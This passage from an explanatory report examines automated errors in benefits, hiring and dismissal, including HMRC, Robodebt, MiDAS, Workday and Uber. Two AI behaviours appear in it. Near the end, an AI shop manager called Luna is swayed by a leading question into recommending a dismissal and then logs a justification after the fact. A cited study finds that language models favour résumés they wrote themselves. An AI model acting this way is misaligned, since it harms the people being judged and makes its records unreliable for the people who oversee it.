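The repairs came within two to four weeks. HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK. HMRC also apologised and backdated the missing money. It cannot say how long the average family went without payments.

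When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments, then another month before deciding whether to end the benefit. Staff again checked payroll records first. HMRC also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and shortened the form. It capped new cases at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. At the lower cap, a similar fault that went unnoticed for a month would have affected about 200 families, and none would have lost a payment before they had a chance to reply.

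The payroll check cannot clear people who are self-employed or live on other benefits. They make up most of the cases, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, and they depend on the month's notice instead.

### How many families wrongly lost payments

Officials and newspapers have given totals that range from about 8,000 to 23,000. Some of the differences reflect the date of the count, and others reflect who is in it:

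| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| End of December, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The November figures come from a minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*). In January 2026, Marks gave MPs the first December count, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and said that 71% of the claimants were eligible. HMRC later found that this count wrongly included people whom staff had screened but never investigated, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises the correction HMRC sent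 to MPs in March. Those people had not lost any payments, and removing them seems to explain why the December figure fell by about 4,200.

For April, the National Audit Office counted 9,010 people as ineligible, while HMRC counted about 9,500. The auditors classed 507 claimants' cases as open rather than ineligible because HMRC had reopened them after the claimants asked for a review.

The National Audit Office's press notice gives the lowest total, "over 8000" genuine claimants. This matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries, but leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check, who belong in a count of wrongful suspensions because HMRC had stopped their payments too. Press reports of more than 17,000 families used the uncorrected December figure, and later reports of 13,700 used the February figure. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly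 cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) refers to 23,000 families "wrongly stripped" of the benefit, but that figure covers everyone whose payments HMRC suspended, including the thousands it found ineligible.

The best current figure is therefore about 14,400, or 61% of those suspended. It may be slightly too low, because HMRC treats people who never reply as having left the country, and some may still live in the UK. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between February and July as people asked for reviews, and The Detail reports that around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

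Early counts were misleading in the opposite direction, because eligible families had good reason to answer quickly, while people who had moved abroad often did not answer, and HMRC could close their cases only after a deadline had passed. When Marks gave evidence in January, HMRC had confirmed only 5% of the claimants as ineligible, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, remarked that this was a lot of pain for such a result. The share of closed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

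### What the missing check explains

The 61% ineligibility rate in the pilot is a share of the enquiries that HMRC opened after the payroll check. To compare the pilot with the rollout, the National Audit Office also counted the cases that the check had removed. On that basis, 54% of matches were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout.

Dropping the upfront check is the best-known mistake in the rollout, but it accounts for a minority of the wrongful suspensions. The late check cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible claimants in the April count. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even if staff had done the same check at the start, because HMRC would still have suspended payments before making enquiries. That rule came from the pilot, which HMRC considered a success.

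The check explains only part of the fall in accuracy. If staff had removed the 5,327 before opening enquiries, 49% of the remaining claimants would have been ineligible, well below the pilot's 61%. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision to accept confirmation by phone, and the auditors agree that this probably made it easier to show eligibility. If so, some people who had left the UK may have kept their benefit. The five-year search may also have brought in more families with old, incomplete travel records, but no published figures separate the two effects.

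### What the scheme saved

The scheme also found thousands of people who should not have been receiving child benefit. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. That is about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so the estimate probably includes payments that would otherwise have continued well into the future. HMRC has not subtracted the cost of correcting wrongly stopped payments. Compensation was a tiny part of that cost, with £3,200 paid to 51 people in total by April 2026.

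Even so, the savings are large. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep trying such methods. HMRC also considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, but that would have put a small burden on millions of people. The results since the restart are encouraging. By late July, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so completed cases. The final share will be higher if ineligible claimants are again slower to show up in the figures.

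But the savings do not justify suspending payments without notice, because notice would have cost little. An extra month of child benefit is worth about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying it to all 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost between £1 million and £2 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. HMRC would still have saved almost all of the £60 million, and most of the 14,400 eligible families could have replied before losing any money.

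HMRC had judged the risk of wrongly flagging families to be "remote" and "tolerable", according to documents obtained for The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. In its equality assessment, HMRC expected only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants. It also saw an advantage in suspending payments, because this would prompt people to get in touch. People who depend on the money will do so, but only because they have to go without it while HMRC is unsure whether they are eligible.

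In September 2026, Marks told MPs that the scheme would save less than the £350 million the government had expected over five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search further back in the travel records, this time with safeguards against flagging trips that came before the claim.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

HMRC stopped payments after a match, but it treated the match as a reason to ask questions. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and used it to make fraud findings without human review until August 2015.

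A US federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). It began with a discrepancy, often between the earnings reported by a claimant and those reported by an employer. Some discrepancies arose because the program spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and properly claimed benefits in March could then appear to have had undeclared wages in March.

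MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire with ten days to reply. It often went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. If the person did not reply, the program found them guilty of fraud by default. Some answers also led to a fraud finding. For a question about why the person had believed they were entitled to the benefits, the questionnaire listed replies that could be read as admissions.

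Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two wage records is not evidence of intent. The agency's rule inferred intent when a person didn't reply or ticked a certain box. At the time, Michigan law allowed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a $5,000 debt before interest.

People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know there was anything to appeal. After that, the agency could take money from their wages and intercept their state and federal tax refunds. To an employer who received an order to withhold wages, the debt looked valid, and nothing indicated that a program had inferred it from an unanswered questionnaire. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court described how the agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refunds in June 2015, then withdrew its finding against him that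 September.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made on its own and found that 85% were wrong, according to Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money, since someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake, but the agency had no basis for penalizing them.

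Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were also wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much the staff helped. But errors were still very common even with some human involvement.

### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging error over a whole year. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the country's benefits, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several names until late 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. When these did not match the income someone had reported, the benefits agency could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

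A hypothetical benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They truthfully report no income while on the benefit and receive 13 × $600 = $7,800.

The averaging rule spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. At that income the benefit would be $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. The rule therefore calculates an overpayment of $5,200, although the person received what they were due. A 10% penalty raises the debt to $5,720.

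In this example, the tax office has the right annual income and the claimant reported the right fortnightly income. The error comes from how the two are compared, so cleaner data would not have helped. The more sharply someone's income changed between work and unemployment, the larger the false debt could be, which made the rule especially unsuitable for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who later gave expert evidence to the official inquiry, wrote about the problem in 2017. He recalls in Austaxpolicy that he had thought the agency could not possibly be comparing incomes this way.

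An unexplained gap between the two income records triggered the process. Before Robodebt, officials had examined the file, talked to the recipient and, where necessary, used legal powers to get information from employers. Under the new scheme, the recipient had to disprove the figure, as the Royal Commission explains in a passage of its report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. That could mean finding payslips from a job they had left years earlier, since the scheme went back to the 2010-11 financial year. Anyone who could not disprove the figure faced a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty.

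The agency collected the debts by deducting money from people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds and passing debts to private collectors. Deanna Amato, who lost a tax refund, brought a test case that ended in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. That month, the government also stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme had already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about three years before the government acted.

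In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to refund it. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more.

The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devotes a chapter to the scheme's costs, including the "unreality of its projected savings". HMRC's estimate is better supported. A missing return flight is weak evidence that someone has emigrated, but HMRC could strengthen it with payroll records and the claimant's reply. Robodebt relied on averaged income, which is no evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. To establish a real debt, the Australian agency would have had to obtain the payslips or ask the employer, and the scheme had been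 designed to avoid that work.

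## Hiring errors that carry forward

When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the error is harder to notice than when a family's child benefit is wrongly stopped. The applicant usually gets the same short email as other rejected applicants, or no reply, and has no particular reason to suspect an error. The employer can't see it either, because it never finds out how the applicant would have done the job.

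### From résumé to rejection

An online application typically goes through four steps. A parser, a program that turns a document into database fields, extracts details such as job titles and dates. A second program scores the applicant or puts them in a category. A routing rule then uses the score or category to send the applicant to an interview, a test or a rejection list. Finally, a person or a program issues the offer or rejection.

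Suppose a nurse with ten years' experience sends a hospital a résumé laid out in two columns. The parser reads straight across both columns, attaches the dates of a summer job to the nurse's current post, and records one year of experience. The vacancy requires five, so the nurse gets a low score and ranks 340th out of 400 applicants. The later steps all work correctly on the data they receive, but the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, so nobody opens the nurse's original résumé and sees the mistake.

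If the parser had instead credited a new graduate with ten years' experience, the interviewer or the ward staff would probably have noticed. Employers therefore learn about their bad hires but not about the good applicants they rejected.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a screening tool recommends 100 of them. The employer hires ten of the 100, and eight do well. About 80% of the tool's recommendations seem to be right, but the employer can't tell how many good applicants the tool rejected. Perhaps only 80 of the 1,000 applicants would have done well and the tool found them all, or perhaps 200 would have and the tool rejected 120 of them. The employer sees eight good hires out of ten in both cases, and retraining the tool on those hires would not reveal the difference. The employer could check by interviewing 50 of the 900 rejected applicants at random. It could expect to find six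 or seven good candidates in the second case and none in the first.

### ICE's résumé tool

A classification error can also let the wrong people through. In January 2026, NBC News cited two anonymous officials in reporting that a résumé tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had sent new recruits to the wrong training course.

ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while everyone else was supposed to take an eight-week in-person course at a federal academy in Georgia. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, the tool that sorted recruits chose the short course for anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing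 Tech Error* gives the example of a "compliance officer". Officials called the tool AI, but a simple keyword search would make the same mistake.

Some of these recruits reached field offices without taking the academy course. The offices give new officers extra training before sending them out, and the officials thought the recruits had probably received it. ICE found the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge. Staff then began checking résumés by hand and recalling people to the academy.

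The officials did not know how many recruits the error had affected, or whether any had made arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, told The Daily Beast that it had affected about 200 of 12,000 hires. The department said all of them had reported for full training and nobody had gone on enforcement duty without it, but did not explain how it had counted them. One of the officials said the retraining had kept ICE from putting 10,000 new officers on the street in 2025. But 200 recruits are too few to explain that, since the other 11,800 hires would still have exceeded 10,000.

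The officials also said the tool had classified most applicants as police officers. This is weak evidence of a large error, because the department expected experienced officers to make up more than 85% of new hires anyway.

The same label may have affected background checks as well as training. *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that recruits with police experience also faced lighter background checks. It does not mention the résumé tool. There is no public evidence that ICE used the tool's categories for vetting, but if it did, one misread word would have weakened both training and vetting. The whistleblower, who ran a vetting unit, also said that his staff had to clear recruits without fingerprints or the full security form, which left them less information for catching a mistake.

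ICE described a human check on at least some of its résumé screening. Its chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk that AI had helped his office sort résumés from about 60,000 applications in three or four days, and that a person validated the results. Goetz was discussing technology jobs, so this may have been a different tool.

### The same rejection at many employers

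The nurse could apply to another hospital, but that would help only if the hospital used different software that read the résumé correctly.

Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and a suitable applicant applies to five employers. If each employer has its own tool and the errors are independent, the chance of five wrongful rejections is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 5. In both cases, suitable applicants pass an average of four screenings out of five, but with a shared tool the same people receive all the wrongful rejections.

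This concentration of bad results on the same people is called *outcome homogenisation*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company interviews the same applicants and none interviews the rest. One possible cause is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms.

Monoculture can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that take turns hiring, each using either its own ranking of applicants or a more accurate one from a shared vendor. The firms may hire weaker applicants when they all use the vendor's ranking, because no firm has its own ranking that might identify someone the vendor ranked too low. However, *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a different model in which a shared algorithm made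 firms worse off but could benefit the average applicant.

The best measurement comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The training data therefore did not show how any rejected applicant would have performed in the job.

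The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position, so they were unlikely to look at anyone the model did not recommend. The vendor also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache or a slow connection would carry the same results into every application during that time.

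Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent at that rate, only about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions, and about 1 in 6,000 for all ten. That comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the real figures were also higher than a baseline Bommasani and colleagues calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

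Employers shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both. But few people applied to two such employers, so most of the repeated rejections came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

These figures do not show how many of the rejections were mistakes. Independent interviewers would also keep rejecting someone who was unsuited to the work, and the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was no more common than would be expected if companies decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which could account for some of the difference.

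Bommasani and colleagues also had the vendor run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but nobody can apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, people needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Even then, a recommendation only gets someone into the group that a recruiter considers.

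Language models may screen applicants differently from games, but they can also produce shared errors. The study of correlated errors by Kim, Garg and colleagues included a résumé-screening task. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Someone who writes their own résumé would unknowingly face that disadvantage at every employer using such a model.

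### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is considering whether a software vendor can be liable for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The suit concerns three features, which compare the skills in a résumé with those in a job advert, rate how well an application fits the job, and search for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

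The court has ruled on who may sue Workday and under which laws, but not on whether its software discriminated against anyone. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 people did. She later held that job applicants can sue over a tool's effect on older people, according to HR Dive. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including those under California law (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

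In September the applicants asked to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The applicants rely heavily on statistics. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants' experts found that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. Differences that large are almost certainly not due to chance. But with enough data, even a small gap can be many standard deviations. If a million Black and a million White people applied and employers rejected about 90% of each group, a gap of less than one percentage point would be 18 standard deviations.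 The number of standard deviations alone therefore does not show how large the disadvantage was, or whether the software caused it.

The applicants also point to rejections that arrived at night and on weekends. This timing suggests automation, but the automation could be an employer's own fixed rule, such as one that rejects anyone without a required licence.

Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it. Workday adds that 112 employers had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway, and a feature could make rejection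 noticeably more likely without changing what a typical applicant experiences.

Combining data from many employers can also hide discrimination. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That is above 0.8, the threshold below which US regulators may investigate. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

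### Background checks that match the wrong person

Applicants can still lose a job because of an error after they receive an offer. Many employers make offers conditional on a background check, in which a screening company searches criminal records for the applicant's name. This search is data matching and needs no AI. If it returns a conviction, the employer's rules may require withdrawing the offer.

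Even a match on both name and date of birth can be wrong. If 40,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, or about 25,600 days, each of them shares a date of birth with one or two others on average. A middle name or an address would rule out most false matches.

In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered two affiliated screening companies, General Information Services and e-Backgroundchecks.com, to pay $10.5 million to affected consumers and a $2.5 million penalty. The bureau faulted how they checked the records of people with common names or nicknames. Crude name matching was also at issue in the Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), although that case concerned credit reports. TransUnion had compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The class included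 8,185 people with alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses over about seven months.

*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, 2024) compared private background checks with official state records for 101 people in New Jersey. In the checks that US consumer-reporting law regulates, 60% of the people had at least one false entry, and 90% had at least one real entry missing. All 101 had criminal records, so these rates do not apply to job applicants in general.

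Applicants in the US can dispute a false report, but the employer does not have to keep the job open while the screening company investigates. Someone who has already resigned from their old job can end up unemployed. Correcting one company's report may not prevent another wrongful rejection, because other screening companies may hold copies of the same record.

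## Dismissal and deactivation by automated rule

An error can also cause someone to lose a job they already have. A worker with years of service can more easily show that a record is wrong than a rejected applicant can, but this helps only if someone with the power to stop the dismissal will listen.

### Umair Ayyub and the 85% rule

Umair Ayyub of Canberra started driving for Uber in September 2018. He completed more than 18,000 passenger trips, then made more than 5,800 food deliveries for Uber Eats. On 8 July 2025 the company *deactivated* him, removing his access to the platform through which he got work. A three-member Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ruled on 10 April 2026 that this was unfair. *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, describes the case in detail.

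The trigger was Uber's fixed rule that 85% of a courier's ratings had to be positive. Customers and merchants could give a delivery a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. Uber introduced the rule in late 2024 but did not tell Ayyub about it until 21 February 2025, and it counted some ratings from before couriers knew about the rule. It also never disclosed how it calculated the result. One test used a running total that began when the courier received an "educational" notice, and another required 85% positive ratings across the last ten rated trips.

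Software sent the warnings and then a preliminary deactivation notice, with no human involvement. In the 100 rated trips before that notice, Ayyub had 20 negative ratings, nine of them without an explanation. One merchant complained that Ayyub had no delivery bag, although he gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

People became involved only after the notice. A review team in the Philippines or India read Ayyub's reply but could consider only five prescribed matters. He had written about Canberra's parking and traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings, none of which was on the list. Uber made its decision on 3 June and took five weeks to tell him. The delay could have served as a hold, giving him time to challenge the decision before it took effect, but he did not know about the decision.

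The bench held that Australia's deactivation code requires the platform to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". The reviewers did not meet that standard, because they could not consider most of what Ayyub had told them. The bench also found the 85% threshold unreasonable as Uber had applied it, and faulted Uber for giving notice late and not telling Ayyub that a union could help him. It ordered Uber to reactivate him and told the two sides to work out his lost pay.

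Uber had reason to think its rule was lawful. Two earlier commission decisions had found the 85% threshold reasonable, and a deputy president had ruled against Ayyub in January. The applicants in those two cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had a union and a barrister who raised points the commission had not considered. Uber also cannot watch its couriers work, so it depends on customers to report cold food or missing orders.

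Couriers had even less protection a few years earlier. SBS's *Uber Eats driver fights back over sacking for poor rating* describes Amita Gupta, who allegedly lost her work in 2019 after a delivery ten minutes late took her rating below 85%. The commission first rejected her claim because it considered her an independent contractor. A 2024 law has narrowed this gap in protection.

Reactivation alone does not undo the harm. In another Uber case, according to the law firm Piper Alderman, the company had already restored a driver's access voluntarily, but the commission also ordered it to treat the driver as having worked regularly throughout the suspension. A worker needs six months on a platform to qualify for protection, so a gap in the record could make a reinstated driver easier to remove the next time.

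### How much a rating varies by chance

Suppose 88% of a courier's customers approve of the service, which is above Uber's standard, and that ratings are independent of one another. In a window of ten ratings, the courier needs at least nine positive ones, since eight out of ten is only 80%. The probability of getting nine or ten is

10 × 0.88⁹ × 0.12 + 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 66%

The courier therefore falls below 85% in about 34% of ten-rating windows. With a hundred ratings the figure drops to about 14%. The same calculation for other couriers gives:

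| True approval rate | Below 85% in 10 ratings | Below 85% in 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 26% | 4% |
| 88% | 34% | 14% |
| 80% | 62% | 87% |

An 85% rule over ten ratings is in practice a 90% rule, because a courier needs at least nine thumbs-up to pass. The rule also misses many bad couriers, since 38% of those with a true rate of 80% would pass. If a platform keeps testing, good couriers become more likely to fail at some point. Over four separate windows of ten ratings, a courier with a true rate of 88% has about an 81% chance of falling below the line at least once.

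Using a hundred ratings is much fairer to good couriers, but it is slow. If customers rate 7.2% of deliveries, collecting a hundred ratings takes about 1,400 deliveries, and a careless courier could disappoint many customers in that time. A platform could compromise by using the short window to send advice and the long one to decide whether a courier keeps their work.

Chance alone probably does not explain Ayyub's score. A courier with a true rate of 88% would get 20 or more negative ratings out of 100 only about 1.5% of the time. But among 10,000 such couriers, about 150 would score that low by chance, and a rule based only on the score would treat them all as poor performers. Ayyub's later improvement is also weak evidence, because the 85.7% rating he reached after the final warning could come from as few as seven ratings, six of them positive.

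Uber's running total nevertheless kept him below the threshold. Earlier ratings weigh heavily in such a total, even when a worker improves. A courier who starts with 16 positive ratings out of 20 and then gets 90% approval needs another 20 ratings to reach 85%. If customers rate 7.2% of deliveries, that takes about 280 deliveries.

The customers who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a courier satisfies 950 of 1,000 customers. If 6% of the satisfied customers and 30% of the other 50 leave ratings, the courier gets 57 positive ratings and 15 negative ones. The response rate is 7.2%, and the courier's score is 57 out of 72, or 79%, although 95% of the customers were satisfied. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the extra ones would have the same bias. The bias could also run the other way, if satisfied customers were more likely to respond. Uber could check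 for bias by surveying a random sample of customers who had left no rating.

Ratings also reflect conditions that workers do not control. The Contrarian, an opinion site, recounts the case of Stephen Normandin, who delivered packages for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years with excellent ratings. In August 2020 Amazon began giving him predawn stops at locked apartment complexes and delivery lockers that would not open. His ratings fell, and weeks later Amazon dismissed him by letter without his manager's involvement. Comparing his ratings with those of drivers on similar routes would have separated much of the effect of these stops from the quality of his work.

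### Complaints about safety

Uber has a better argument for acting on thin evidence when a passenger reports danger. Missing a real threat does far more harm than missing a late delivery, so deactivating a driver is justified at a lower probability that the report is true. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* describes a 2026 case in which riders had accused a driver of speeding, making sexual comments and touching a passenger without consent. The commission ordered Uber to reinstate him because its notices were too vague to answer and it had not investigated properly. When he asked for details, Uber's chatbot sent replies that the commission called "nonsensical".

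Uber says that pressing riders for statements can retraumatise them. Its regional head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, also objects that the commission expects Uber to prove that something happened, when the code requires only a reasonable belief that it did, according to HeadTopics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations*. Suspending a driver quickly while someone investigates would protect passengers without treating an unexamined complaint as a finding. An innocent driver would still lose some income, so the investigation has to be short or the suspension paid.

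### Ibrahim Diallo's lapsed contract

In a 2018 blog post, software developer Ibrahim Diallo described being locked out of one system after another eight months into a three-year contract with a company in Los Angeles. No one had complained about him. His manager, who had been laid off and was working from home until leaving, had not renewed his contract in the company's new computer system, so the system flagged him as a former employee. Each completed order then triggered another, according to Diallo's explanation, quoted by Slashdot. One order disabled his key card, which led to an email telling security about the dismissal, and others closed his Windows account and his account with Jira, a program for tracking work.

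Security staff escorted Diallo out. His new manager and a director wanted him to stay, but neither could stop the process. In a passage reposted on Nexa, an Italian mailing list, Diallo recalls three weeks of emails in which increasingly senior people took up his case without success. The system's messages, in red, listed what to disable next.

The cascade spread because many systems rely on employment status. In a large company, a personnel database may hold one field that reads "active" or "ended". Payroll uses it to decide whom to pay, the building's security system to decide whose card opens the door, and the computer network to decide who can log in. None of these systems checks whether the contract really ended, because that is the personnel department's job. One wrong entry can therefore stop someone's wages, lock them out and make them look like an intruder if they try to come in.

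Changing the field back to "active" may not repair the damage. Some systems can close an account but have no command to restore it, and Diallo wrote that nothing could re-enable his card once the order to disable it had gone out. Although his managers had authority over his work, the other systems acted only on the record.

Companies have good reason to close accounts quickly, since an angry former employee who can still log in might copy or delete files. But a lapsed contract date is much weaker evidence of a dismissal than a manager's instruction. When a date lapses, a company could suspend access in an easily reversible way and ask for confirmation. It would need to ask more than one person, because in this case the query would have gone to the manager who had failed to renew the contract.

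The AI Incident Database's *Employee Automatically Terminated by Computer Program* lists 20 reports of the case and attributes it to an allegedly "artificially intelligent" personnel system. The reports mostly retell Diallo's own account, which describes an ordinary chain of fixed rules. An article in The Conversation instead attributes the failure to a lack of AI, because the system didn't have the knowledge to recognise that something was wrong. An AI agent might have detected that a man with two years left on his contract and a full workload was unlikely to have left, or it might have accepted the status field as correct, as the other programs did.

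### Luna and the late employee

In August 2026, news reports described what seemed to be the first dismissal by an AI manager. Andon Labs, a research startup, had given an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to run a shop in San Francisco at a profit. Luna hired the staff. The shop's logs show that people did much of the deciding about the dismissal, but Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented it as a decision by Claude, the model Luna runs on.

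The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI agent, had written a handbook that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory, and Luna excused each late arrival. When the employee said they would arrive at 10:45 one morning, Luna replied "no problem at all", according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. The employee clocked in at 11:08 that day.

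Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then proposed a verbal warning and noted that no earlier formal step was on file. A staff member replied that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness, and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admitted that this was "a leading question". Luna recommended dismissal only after that exchange. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

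The staff member's message changed Luna's mind, although the attendance record had not changed. The new information was a claim about conversations that Luna had not witnessed. The company that had steered Luna towards dismissal also later reviewed the result, so the review was not independent. After the decision, Luna recorded that the employee had left the shop unattended and wrote that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit".

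Andon Labs defends the outcome. Petersson says a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and a remaining co-worker, Felix Carson, agrees. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says it would block an illegal or unethical decision. The article also says Luna had given warnings and arranged training for months, which is hard to reconcile with the log entry about the lack of formal steps. Whether Luna gave those warnings affects how fair the dismissal was. Most employers would dismiss someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts, but an employee whose manager keeps saying that lateness is fine may reasonably believe it.

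In *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Corbeels (2026) argues that the main issue is who remains accountable once a recommendation becomes an employment action. Andon Labs acknowledged its part and shared the logs. Another employer could ask the same leading question, keep the logs private and tell the worker that the AI had decided.

### The Meta layoffs

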